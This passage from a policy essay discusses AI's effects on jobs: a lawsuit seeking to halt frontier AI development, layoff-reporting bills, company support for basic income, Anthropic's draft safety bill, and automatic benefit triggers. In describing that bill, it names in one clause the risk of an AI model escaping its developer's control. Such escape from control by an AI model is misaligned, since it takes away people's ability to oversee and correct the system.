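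On 12 November several nonprofits, including Public Citizen, asked a court in San Francisco to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and quotes company leaders' warnings about the danger. A court could act without waiting for Congress, though judges may be reluctant to halt an industry over harm that hasn't happened yet.

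Collecting better data on jobs would be much less controversial. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025 would require large companies and federal agencies to report how many workers they lay off and how many jobs they leave unfilled because of AI. The count of unfilled jobs would be especially useful, since slower hiring accounts for most of the harm seen so far. But employers would still decide whether to attribute a layoff or an unfilled job to AI. New York added a checkbox about automation to its layoff notices in March 2025, and for months no employer ticked it.

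### What AI companies propose

AI companies tend to support help for displaced workers and rules the companies find acceptable. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026) focuses on financial support, which it says is easier to provide than new jobs, though it also says society should keep looking for ways to stay at full employment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has long been interested in basic income. Both ideas would help people while letting the companies keep selling software that replaces workers, with taxpayers covering much of the cost.

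A financial interest doesn't make the research wrong. OpenAI provided $24 million of the nearly $40 million paid out in the cash trial, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. Public research grants helped pay for the analysis. The researchers still published results that disappointed many supporters of basic income.

Anthropic is also a partner in RAISE US, which Gina Raimondo launched with $500 million to help workers change jobs. In Masters of Scale's *A bipartisan fight for workers in the age of AI*, Raimondo argues against both basic income and slower AI development. The fund can pay for useful experiments, but spread over 15 million displaced workers it is about $33 each.

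The conflict of interest is clearer in a draft safety bill that Anthropic has shown to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Developers could pay their own evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the result. The bill would also override some state rules.

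Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft bill puts the company's business ahead of safety and could make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Anthropic calls the proposals sensible and says it has promoted them openly since June. A high threshold for government intervention protects developers from arbitrary orders, which Anthropic has reason to fear after its dispute with the Pentagon, but it would also leave the government unable to act on serious risks below that threshold.

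### Acting now or waiting for better data

Waiting helps a government avoid acting on a wrong forecast, which can do harm, for example by taxing automation that would have raised pay. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* makes a similar case against large new programmes such as basic income, which require difficult decisions about who qualifies and who runs them.

Governments that wait for clear data on AI job losses may act too late. American job figures can't yet show how many people AI has displaced, and a state that replaces its benefits computers only after a wave of layoffs will pay people months late. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) argues that the case for starting now doesn't depend on which forecast is right. The labour economist Kathryn Anne Edwards doubts that AI will leave a large group of people permanently without work, but she still wants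 the government to repair the safety net now (*An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*, Platformer).

Faster benefit payments, wage insurance and incident reports would be useful even if AI displaced hardly anyone, so there is little reason to delay them. A universal income or a heavy automation tax would be an expensive mistake if fears of job loss proved wrong, but governments can prepare the details without introducing either yet.

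Congress could also legislate now for benefits to last longer automatically once unemployment has risen by, for example, half a percentage point, so that families wouldn't have to wait for a vote. Unemployment alone would be a poor trigger because it can fall while people are leaving the labour force, as it did in November. Adding the share of 22-to-25-year-olds who have a job would make the trigger respond sooner to a hiring freeze. The trigger would also respond to slumps unrelated to AI, but people who lost their income in one would need the money just as much.
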